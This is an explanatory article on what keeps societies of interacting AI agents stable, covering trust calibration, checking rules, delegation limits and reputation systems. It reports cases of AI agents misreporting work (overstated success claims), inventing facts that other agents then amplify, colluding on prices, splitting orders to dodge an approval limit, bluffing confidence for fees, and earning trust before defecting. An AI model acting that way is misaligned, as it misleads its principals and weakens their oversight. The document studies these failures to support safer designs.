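# Conditions for stability in societies of interacting AI agents: trust, delegation, accountability, correctability and diversity

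## What it means for a society of AI agents to be stable

An AI agent is a software system that uses a large language model to pursue a goal in a loop. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment interface, observes the result, and repeats. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers once and from a fixed script that calls a language model at set points. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as one with more than one agent, in which the agents can affect what each other does or knows. Two agents that edit the same calendar or react to each other's prices form such a system, even if they never converse and nobody meant to connect them. An agent society is a larger multi-agent system in which many agents, often with different owners, exchange messages, work or money over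 time. Each agent works on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal.

Societies of AI agents are still new. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents from different business functions. The common arrangements were simpler, such as a coding assistant that starts helper agents for sub-tasks, or a router that sends a customer's query to one specialist.

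Trade between firms has gone further, at least in procurement. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* (Holland, 2026) gives figures from Keelvar, the sourcing platform Holland founded and runs. In December 2025, suppliers' bidding agents answered buyers' sourcing agents in 74 events, each a single request for bids. In July 2026 they did so in 1,420 events, about 8% of that month's total, although the three-month average was only 668. Suppliers on Keelvar encode their pricing logic once and the software computes each bid from it, so many of these bidders may be closer to calculators than to agents in the sense above. The figures are good evidence that firms let software run both sides of a bidding round, but weaker evidence about language models.

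There is less evidence on open-ended bargaining between language models. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week market in the company's San Francisco office, Claude models bargained over the belongings of 69 employees and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human intervention once trading began. In parallel runs, a weaker model represented some of the employees. They got worse prices, and a survey afterwards suggested that they had not noticed. The employees had different interests, but they were all colleagues and every agent was a Claude model, so the market was a milder test than trade between firms would be.

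### A purchasing example

Suppose a manufacturer needs 10,500 bearings. Its purchasing agent holds the order and the budget, and delegates most of the work. A sourcing company's search agent looks for suppliers and collects quotes from their sales agents. The manufacturer's own price-checking agent compares the quotes with past invoices and market prices. A payment company's agent pays the supplier whose offer the purchasing agent accepts.

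The manufacturer is imaginary, but systems like parts of the chain are already in use. Reid and colleagues mention Pactum, whose agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. They also mention Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete a purchase. The merchant and both parties' banks can see that an agent made the purchase.

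### Stability, and why settling down is not enough

A society of agents is stable if, after a disturbance, the effects stay bounded, people can trace and correct them, and useful work resumes. The disturbance might be a wrong number, an attack, an outage, or an update that changes how one model behaves.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical disturbance at another manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. The procurement agent orders material for 105,000 units and pays extra to expedite it. The planning agent moves workers off other product lines, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions. The effects do not stay bounded, because every handover makes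 the error more expensive, and useful work on the other product lines suffers. Recovery takes more than correcting the forecast, because the supplier and logistics contracts bind other companies. As Reid and colleagues note in their 2026 report, an organisation cannot reverse a commitment alone once it involves another organisation, and recourse takes as long as human or legal processes require.

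Applying the definition requires judgement about how large a loss still counts as bounded and how long useful work may pause. A manufacturer and its smallest supplier would probably set these limits differently.

Mathematicians use "stable" in another sense. If x_t is the state of all the agents at step t and f is the rule that produces the next state, then x_{t+1} = f(x_t). A fixed point is a state x* with f(x*) = x*, so a system that reaches it stays there. The fixed point is stable if a system that starts close to x* remains close, and asymptotically stable if the system also converges to x* over time. Both conditions can hold even when x* is a bad state to be in.

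Suppose nine agents each judge a claim true or false, and in every round each adopts the majority position. If all nine believe a false claim, nothing changes from round to round, so this is a fixed point. If a person then corrects four of them, the other five still form a majority, and one round later all nine are wrong again. The group is stable in the mathematical sense because it returns to its fixed point after a disturbance, even though the disturbance here was a correction.

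Something close to this happened in a public experiment that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). Several agents shared a file system. One hallucinated a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file with a name that implied 93 contacts. The remaining agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted, and the whole group turned to recovering it, although people repeatedly told them that there had never been a list. The group had settled on a false belief that nobody could correct, and useful work had stopped.

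A society of agents can also be stable, in the sense that matters here, without settling. The purchasing chain never settles, because prices move, suppliers drop out and new orders arrive every day. It can still be stable if a bad quote costs little, can be traced, and does not block the next order.

### Why testing agents one at a time does not suffice

Testing each agent thoroughly and admitting only those that pass does not guarantee a well-behaved society. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, each fine-tuned on a different driving convention. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both, and each chose an action. Unspecialised models failed to clear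 a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Even if each specialised model followed its own convention perfectly, the two could still block the emergency vehicle. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current agents. But the problem does not depend on weak models, because the two conventions were incompatible and the drivers had no chance to agree on one.

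Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Their 2025 report lists six failure modes that matter even when one organisation controls every agent, and illustrates them with hypothetical examples.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error passes to the next, which builds on it without checking | The sales chart misread as 105K units |
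| Inter-agent communication failure | Sender and receiver attach different meanings to a message, or details drop out | A grid agent reports a damaged substation as "stable", a publicity agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents with the same or similar base models fail on the same input | Five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one model, miss the same scheme |
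| Conformity bias | Agents adopt and reinforce a peer's mistake | A panel of strategy agents follows an early speaker into a plan with social media and little else |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on a poor model of what the others know or will do | One agent stocks up on games consoles for a forecast boom while another raises the price by 250%, which kills the boom |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents with different targets work against each other | One agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so another splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 |

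Testing agents individually is still useful, because cascades begin with one agent's mistake and more reliable agents start fewer of them. But testing the publicity agent alone would not reveal a problem with announcing good news when a substation is "stable", and testing one fraud detector cannot reveal that the other four share its blind spot. These faults lie in the relation between agents, so a tester has to run the agents together to see them.

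Hammond and colleagues sort failures differently, by the agents' objectives and whether cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal, as in the driving experiment. Conflict is failure to cooperate when goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues include any such outcome in which some party could have done better without another doing worse, so a depleted fishery counts as well as a war. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically at a third party's expense. In the purchasing example, the search agent and the price-checking agent miscoordinate if one quotes a price per bearing and the other reads it as the price per box. The purchasing agent and a sales agent are in conflict if they bargain so hard that they lose a deal that would have suited both. Two sales agents collude if they work together to keep their quotes high.

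There is evidence for the latter two. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in GovSim, a benchmark in which models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. According to Hammond and colleagues, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. They also cite German petrol stations, which began adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017 and saw margins rise by 28% in markets with two competitors. Those algorithms were much simpler than language-model agents, which suggests that collusion does not require much sophistication.

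The distinction matters because better models should help with only part of the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because they also get better at pursuing their own side's advantage.

Good conduct can also put agents at a disadvantage. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Harry Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten carry on and bring home the catch. If nothing else changes, fewer boats will turn back next time. Similarly, a developer could train ninety agents to be scrupulous and the other ten could still come to dominate, so Bariach and Law want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

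### Three tiers of governance

The conditions that anyone can impose on agents depend on who governs them. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute, distinguishes three tiers based on the minimum common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and has authority over the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or a platform sets. Reid and colleagues compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and is routine because an international framework connects them. In open environments, nobody governs the whole system.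 An agent may not know whom its counterpart works for, or even whether the counterpart is an agent, so distrust is the sensible default.

The purchasing example can span all three tiers. The purchasing and price-checking agents belong to one company, while the sourcing and payment companies take part under contracts and platform terms. If the search agent then returns a quote from an unknown supplier's agent on the open web, no shared rules govern that link. Firms can also change tier without noticing. For example, a service desk designed for human customers becomes part of a system with several owners as soon as a customer sends an agent instead. Tiers don't always follow company boundaries either, since two divisions with separate authority may need a federated arrangement inside one firm.

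Reid and colleagues see two options for an organisation in the open tier. It can restrict its agent to narrow tasks and few tools, which makes the agent much less useful, or it can let the agent deal only with others that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards. The second option requires identity registers and reputation systems, and most of that infrastructure is still immature.

### Rules between agents as a source of order

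The idea that order can come from rules between agents, and not only from good agents, is much older than language models. Hobbes argued in 1651 that people escape constant strife by submitting to a common power. In 1992, the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz gave the classic statement of the idea for software. Their "social laws" forbid certain actions in certain situations. A law is useful if every agent that obeys it can still reach its goals, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. The usual example is robots on a grid, where one-way lanes prevent collisions without negotiation at the crossings but make routes longer. The law must forbid enough to prevent collisions, but not so much that robots can't reach some of their goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every large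 system.

A social law of this kind assumes that the agents obey. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had every temptation not to. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that communities had managed, in some cases for centuries, without dividing them into private property or handing them to the state. Eight principles recurred in the arrangements that lasted:

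- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that fit local conditions
- a say for most users in changing the rules
- monitors who answer to the users
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences
- cheap and quick ways to settle disputes
- outside authorities that respect the users' right to organise
- for large systems, layers of organisation nested inside one another

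Social laws seem to suit singular governance, where a designer can build compliance in, while Ostrom's principles seem to suit federated governance better, since members have their own interests and have to watch one another. Neither applies fully to AI agents. Ostrom's herders and fishers had to keep living with their neighbours, while Reid and colleagues point out that agents' identities are transient and that dismissal or liability does not deter them. A penalty therefore has to reach the agent's principal to have much effect. In the open tier, even Ostrom's first principle fails, because it requires knowing who the users are and nobody can identify them.

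Five conditions adapt this tradition to agents that delegate work to one another. They do not remove the motive to collude or to overuse a shared resource, but they can limit the damage and make it easier to find. For the purchasing chain they come to this:

- Trust is calibrated when each agent relies on another only as far as that agent's actual reliability warrants, so that a quote from a careless search agent gets a closer check.
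- Delegation has limits when each handover may narrow authority but never widen it, so that a payment agent with permission to pay one invoice cannot pass on permission to pay two.
- Accountability is traceable when people can find the agent and the step that caused a failure, and an identified person or organisation has to explain the outcome and bear its consequences.
- The chain is correctable when an authorised party can stop a mistaken order, keep it stopped, repair the damage and restart purchasing.
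- Diversity is sufficient when the agents that check one another differ enough in model, training and habits that they do not all miss the same mistake.

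## When one agent should check another's work

An agent that finishes a task usually sends back a report, which may be wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers with logs of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went further than the logs supported. They also collected 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 69% overstated success, for example by saying a fix had worked when the same error returned immediately. A report with one unsupported claim may still describe mostly sound work, but an agent that accepts every report will regularly rely on claims that are false or unsupported.

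To keep its trust calibrated, an agent that receives another's work needs a way to decide whether each piece is worth checking. If it checks every report in full, it redoes the work and may save no effort by delegating.

### The checking rule

Let p be the chance that the peer's work is right, L the loss from acting on an error, and c the cost of a check that always finds the error. An agent that uses the work unchecked loses L with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. An agent that checks pays c and avoids the loss. It should therefore check when

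(1 − p) × L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L.

Suppose a wrong quote from the search agent costs the manufacturer $20 (L = 20) and a price check costs $1 (c = 1). The purchasing agent should then check whenever p, the probability that the quote is correct, is below the threshold of 0.95.

It doesn't know p, but it can estimate it from the search agent's record. After s successes and f failures, a standard estimate is

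p ≈ (1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

The formula goes back to Laplace in the eighteenth century. It treats every newcomer as if it had one success and one failure, so the estimate starts at 0.5 and a single good quote raises it only to 0.67. After 18 successes and no failures, the estimate is 19/20 = 0.95, and a check no longer saves more than it costs. If there has been one failure, the search agent needs 37 successes to reach 0.95 (38/40). In general, a peer with a clean record needs L/c − 2 successes to reach the point where a check only breaks even, and each failure adds another L/c − 1.

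| Loss as a multiple of the cost of a check (L/c) | Threshold for p | Successes needed with no failures | Successes needed after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 3 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 18 | 37 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 198 | 397 |
| 2,000 | 0.9995 | 1,998 | 3,997 |

An agent's trust in a peer should therefore depend on the stakes. If a search agent has given 20 good quotes and no bad ones, the purchasing agent doesn't need to check its quote for a small order but does for a large one. For the largest orders, the purchasing agent will probably never see enough quotes to stop checking.

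The estimate assumes that past jobs resemble the next one and that the peer's reliability stays the same. Good quotes for standard bearings are weak evidence of how well the search agent will handle custom parts, and after an update to its model, the old record may in effect describe a different agent. The starting value of 0.5 is also somewhat arbitrary, and a reputation (a shared record of the peer's conduct towards others) could justify a higher or lower one.

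Real checks also miss errors. Yang and colleagues built an automatic checker that compares each claim in a report with the agent's log. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. That is accurate enough to save effort on many checks, but not to treat a clean result as proof that a report is faithful.

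*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a check can be wrong and the agent can also decline to act. The paper is about whether an agent should re-check its own stored memories, but the decision to check a peer's work has the same form. The agent should go ahead when the possible loss is small, check when it is larger, and decline without checking when it is larger still. Suppose a peer is right 90% of the time, a check gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, and declining means a loss of 5. After a check that confirms the work, the chance of an error is still (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 1.2%. If L, the loss from acting on an error, is above roughly 410, the expected loss from acting is more than 5 even after the check confirms the work, so the agent should decline without checking.

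A check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. In tests on simulated tool-use tasks, a gate built on this principle spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved any harmful action.

### Why some checks should be random

An agent that stops checking another's work may also stop learning how reliable the other agent is. Some errors are discovered later anyway, as when the bearings don't fit, but others, such as a quote 5% above the market price, are found only by checking. If the purchasing agent no longer compares quotes with the market, s and f don't change and the estimate stays at 0.95, even if the search agent has become careless.

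Occasional random checks keep the record current. If the purchasing agent checks 5% of quotes at random, an average of 19 bad quotes get past before it catches one, whatever the search agent's error rate. If it checks 25%, the average is three. With L = 20, the higher rate reduces the average loss before the first catch from 380 to 60, which the agent has to weigh against the cost of the extra checks. The rule above might not justify a check on a single job, but the result also informs decisions about later jobs.

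Random checks matter more when the peer might behave well only until it has earned trust. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models this with repeated games in which checking whether a partner cooperated lowers the checker's payoff. The trusting strategy checks every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin, then checks only at random. If it catches a defection, it goes back to checking every round. An opposing strategy, the exploiter, cooperates until it has earned trust and then always defects. By the paper's formula, in a 50-round game where trust takes three rounds to earn, the exploiter benefits from about 4 rounds of defection if the truster still checks a quarter of the time, and about 21 if the truster checks only 4% of the time.

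Even then, more checking isn't always better. An agent that checks every round and retaliates for each defection can turn one accidental defection into a long feud, while a trusting agent never sees many of these accidents, so it doesn't retaliate. When the model included such accidents, cutting random checks from 25% to 4% increased cooperation in games with a mild temptation to cheat and reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma, where the temptation is strong. An earlier paper in the same line, *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), found that trusting strategies do best when the stakes are intermediate and the interaction lasts many rounds. The percentages are not recommendations for real agents, because these results come from simple strategies with fixed settings, and in the 2025 model lost trust never returns.

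### How much language models check a proven partner

Language models can often tell which of their peers has been reliable. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models used four peers' histories to pick the most reliable one over 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. On harder science questions, the frontier models stayed above 85%, while two small Qwen models were right 40% to 52.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

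Recognising a reliable peer is only useful if the model then checks it less. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested this with a survival game in which checks cost money and mistakes can be fatal. Four agents, A to D, are locked in an escape room and need a four-part password. Each agent knows one part, the answer to its own arithmetic puzzle. For the other parts it sees which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round an agent can do one of three things:

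- pass
- spend one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently
- volunteer a password, choosing which endorsed answer to use for each part

If a volunteer gives the correct password, all surviving agents escape and keep their remaining coins. A wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random.

A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D follows a script, so the experimenter controls when it is wrong. The other agents are never told about D's mistakes and have to infer them, either from conflicting endorsements on D's puzzle or from the death of a volunteer.

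Some models check often regardless of partner, so a raw count of checks would not separate general caution from distrust. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier games. Chen measured trust as how much less the model checks than this baseline when it can remember D's record. The six models were dated releases, or snapshots, from three companies.

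| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory, D always right | With memory, after D fails in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Four models checked about 60–85% less when D was always right. GPT-5.4-mini checked about 40% less, though the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent on whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how much it checked.

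The checking rule shows roughly how much checking the game justifies. An agent that dies loses at most four coins and a check costs one, so L/c is at most 4 if only the agent's own coins count. The agent could then stop checking a peer after two clean games, or after five good ones if the peer had failed once. So it was not reckless for the four models to cut back, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked far more than the stakes justified. The rule also partly explains Chen's finding that trust returns more slowly after a failure than it first forms.

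After D's early failure, the models differed in whom they checked. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D's puzzle, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28% there, up from 3%. Opus and Sonnet kept spreading their checks over the whole team, with about a quarter going to D. Under the checking rule, a failure by D lowers the estimate for D alone, so GPT-5.1's response looks more efficient. Wider checks would make sense if the other agents were likely to share D's error.

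The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D. When D failed in games 1 and 5, Sonnet aimed only 24% at D, about the same as after a single failure. Opus showed a smaller gap, 53% against 37%. The estimate (1 + s) / (2 + s + f) ignores order, so it can't explain this. Two failures in a row may mean that something has broken, which could justify heavier suspicion, but then recent failures should count for more, and the spread-out schedule had the more recent failure.

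Chen suggests that the models base trust on a compressed story, a running summary that each carries from game to game. Two failures in a row may be easier to summarize as "D is unreliable" than two scattered ones. Averaging could also explain part of the gap for Opus, because three of the nine games counted in the spread-out schedule took place before the second failure, but it would not explain Sonnet's result. If Chen is right, a short outage could lead other agents to distrust a peer long after it has recovered.

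Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that never formed trust, did worst. In the scenarios where D sometimes failed, it survived 44% of the time, against 84% for GPT-5.1. Random elimination after nobody volunteered caused 99% of its deaths, and a wrong password caused 1%. It checked 5.6 times per game and volunteered 0.86 times, while GPT-5.1 checked 1.9 times and volunteered 1.7 times.

This doesn't show that distrust caused the deaths. Indecision caused most of every model's deaths, and Flash, an older and smaller model, might have hesitated for other reasons. The game also punishes delay severely, and a game in which one wrong password killed the whole team would probably favour more cautious models. Even in this game, no single way of trusting was best in every condition among the mid-ranked models. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 when D was always right, with 3.79 coins per game against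 3.80, but fell to 1.92 when D failed twice at the start. Sonnet fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

The results come from one game with simple arithmetic and a scripted partner. Each model had five runs with a reliable D and ten with each pattern of failures, so the differences between models are only suggestive. All six model snapshots date from early 2026 or before, and newer models have replaced them.

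### Newer models and needless checks

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven mostly newer models in October. Its benchmark has 324 scenarios with three decisions each, such as whether to rely on a partner, test it, help it or take over its work. The prompt states how the partner behaves and all the costs, so Chu and Huang could compute the best choice exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in all three decisions in 97% of scenarios. The other six models ranged from 57% for Qwen3.8 27B to 82% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

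Needless checking was common, and not only among small models. In 32 scenarios the best first move was to skip testing, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all models, 108 tests were needless, and 61 of those could not have improved the decision. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which skipped 8 of 42.

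Several models also missed chances to learn about a partner through ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more immediately but revealed how good a partner was. In one, an agent could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers, at an expected immediate cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. Reserving both routes showed only that at least one had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was any good, which lowered the expected total cost over three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet 5 made the best first choice in 1 of the 15 scenarios, Haiku 4.5 in none and Sol in all 15. Yet in seven matched scenarios that offered the same information as an explicit audit, Sonnet 5 bought it every time. It seems to have valued the information when it was labelled as a check but overlooked it when it came from how the work was divided.

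A better estimate of p does not necessarily fix this. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 of the scenarios, Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones. Sol's results show that at least one current model can calibrate its trust when it is given the odds. In practice, agents have to estimate the odds themselves, so they could do considerably worse.

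### The contact list that never existed

Agents can also check a claim repeatedly and still not learn that it is false. The agents that searched for a list of 93 contacts, described earlier, were part of the AI Village, a project that gives models from several companies their own computers, a shared chat and an open-ended goal. In June 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

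According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 invented the list, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made the empty file because it misread o3's request to look the list up. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's helpdesk.

The agents had good reason to doubt o3, which had already made up a budget and a phone. At L/c = 20, a peer with two failures needs 56 successes before its claims can go unchecked, and L/c was higher here. According to Tekofsky in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent lost more than eight hours. If asking o3 where the names came from would have taken five minutes, L/c was nearly 400 for the four agents together.

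But a shortage of checks was only part of the problem, since the agents searched for the file repeatedly. Each failed search was evidence that the list had never existed, but they took it as evidence that the list was lost. The checking rule assumes that a check always finds the error, and these searches didn't because the agents could explain away each failure. If they had asked where the list came from, such as which form those 93 people had filled in, the lack of an answer would have been harder to explain away.

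The agents' memories made matters worse. In AI Digest's timeline of the episode, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an organiser tells the agents that one of them probably hallucinated the sign-ups and that all of them then recorded it. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, agents in the AI Village repeatedly summarise their own notes until only the conclusion survives, and the next agent takes it as given. Four memories that contain the same claim can then look like four confirmations, even though all of them go back to o3. If agents recorded who first made a claim and whether anyone checked it, a later agent could tell repetition from confirmation.

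Tekofsky blames sycophantic agreement for spreading the belief, and reports that the project eventually removed o3 because it kept passing on invented information. GPT-5.2, which joined in late 2025, had not shown the same failure. The village runs one copy of each model and has no control group, so the episode shows that such a failure can happen but not how often. Agents in the village could carry on with a false belief for days because nothing forced them to notice the error. Chen's game could not show this danger, because a teammate's error there would sooner or later cause a conflict or a death.

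### When a peer has reason to overstate its confidence

A peer could reduce the need for checking by saying how confident it is in each piece of work. If the search agent said it was 99% sure of one quote and 60% sure of another, the purchasing agent could use those figures as p and check only the second. This works if the search agent is honest and can judge how reliable its work is. But if the sourcing company earns a fee for every quote the manufacturer uses, its agent has an incentive to overstate its confidence.

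*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses this problem for a human user and an AI agent, but the same logic applies when the user is another agent. In each of two rounds, the user can put in some effort to do a task and certainly succeed, or pay the agent a smaller fee to try it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other. It collects the fee even if it fails. Some agents always report honestly, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most in fees. The user can't tell which kind the agent is, and sees how well it performs only after delegating.

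Honest reporting by strategic agents cannot be an equilibrium here. If the user believed that every agent was honest, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck rather than a lie, so bluffing would carry no penalty. A strategic agent with a hard task would therefore bluff, and the user's belief would be wrong. A better reputation can increase bluffing. In the first round, an agent that would keep the user's trust after a failure bluffs on every hard task. An agent that would lose that trust after one failure bluffs only some of the time, provided it cares enough about future fees.

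Reliance can still be rational, because a confident report may be right often enough even with some bluffing. If success is worth r, doing the task oneself costs e and the fee is k, the user should delegate when the chance of success is above

m = 1 − (e − k)/r.

With r = 10, e = 4 and k = 1, m is 0.7. Suppose that 60% of tasks suit the agent, and that it succeeds on 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the agent is strategic, and that strategic agents always claim high confidence. When the agent reports high confidence, the odds that the task suits it are 0.6 to 0.5 × 0.4, or 3 to 1. Arghal and colleagues call these odds the trust index. The user needs odds of at least (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.7), or 2 to 1, so it should act on a confident report, and the agent will then succeed 75% of the time. If the agent is certainly strategic, the odds drop to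 1.5 to 1 and the chance of success to 66%, so the user should do the work itself, whatever the agent reports.

They also put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task, so that any false report came from the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, it was overconfident even outside the game, with an average stated confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 73%. The game's incentives doubled that gap. When the model claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

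With the payoffs that Arghal and colleagues chose, a user who took the agent's reports at face value lost 68% of what an honest agent would have gained them. Of that loss, 71% was unrecoverable even for a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, because the reports no longer contained the necessary information. The experiment gave the model an explicit stake in being hired, so it doesn't show that agents bluff this much by default. But it does suggest that training a model to know its own limits isn't enough if its principal profits from confident reports.

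The purchasing agent can limit the damage by keeping a separate record for each level of confidence a peer states. One failure after a claim of 90% confidence could easily be bad luck. But if the purchasing agent checks 50 randomly chosen quotes that the peer gave with 90% confidence and only 37 are right, bad luck is a poor explanation, because an honest and well-calibrated agent would do that badly only about one time in a thousand. It can then treat "90%" from this peer as roughly 74% and apply the checking rule to that figure.

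## Reputation and identity among agents that have not met

A record of 50 checked quotes helps the purchasing agent only with a peer it already knows. If the search agent finds a new supplier, the purchasing agent has no record of that supplier's sales agent and must start from an estimate of 0.5. Other buyers may have dealt with the same sales agent hundreds of times, and a reputation system lets the purchasing agent draw on their experience. Buyers record how each deal turned out, someone combines the records, and buyers who haven't met the seller read the result before they deal.

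*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), distinguishes reputation from trust. Reputation is an agent's public, verifiable history, while trust is a private threshold that each delegating agent sets for the task at hand. Under the checking rule, the same public record, such as 100 good deals and no bad ones, can therefore satisfy a buyer with a small order but not one with a large order. The proposal would also tie authority to reputation, with spending caps and mandatory oversight for agents that have not yet earned much trust. Tomašev and colleagues did not test the framework.

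Second-hand records deserve less weight than the purchasing agent's own. If the agent counts 18 successes reported by strangers at half weight, its estimate falls from 0.95 to 10/11, or about 0.91. The right discount depends on how easily someone could have faked the reports.

### How EigenTrust combines ratings

One way to discount unreliable reports is to weight each rating by the reputation of whoever gave it. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applies this to file-sharing networks, where strangers download files from one another and some send fakes. The definition is circular, because reputations are calculated from ratings that are themselves weighted by reputation. EigenTrust therefore repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

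Each agent i takes the number of its satisfactory dealings with agent j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives a balance s_ij. It counts negative balances as zero and divides each balance by the total:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0).

The shares c_ij add up to 1, so an agent cannot gain influence by handing out enormous ratings.

Suppose that A, B and C trade with one another. A has a balance of 6 with B and 2 with C, so it gives B a share of 0.75 and C a share of 0.25. B has a balance of 3 with each of the others and gives them half each. C has a positive balance only with A, which gets everything. All three start with a score of 1/3, and in each round every agent passes on its whole score according to its shares:

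new t_j = Σ_i c_ij × t_i.

In the first round, A receives half of B's third and all of C's third, which makes 0.5.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Final | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |

The final scores are an eigenvector of the table of shares, hence the name. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

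EigenTrust scores only compare agents with one another, so C's score of 0.263 does not mean that C does good work 26% of the time. Three excellent agents and three mediocre ones could get identical scores. Because negative balances count as zero, an agent with a terrible record can also look the same as one with no record. A buyer can use the scores to choose which agent to try, but cannot use them as p in the checking rule.

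### Easy tasks and signed credentials

A single score also doesn't show what an agent did to earn it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can earn a high score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose a sales agent has handled 36 orders for standard bearings and 2 for custom parts, all without a fault. Its combined record gives an estimate of 39/40, or 0.975, but its record on custom parts alone gives 3/4, or 0.75.

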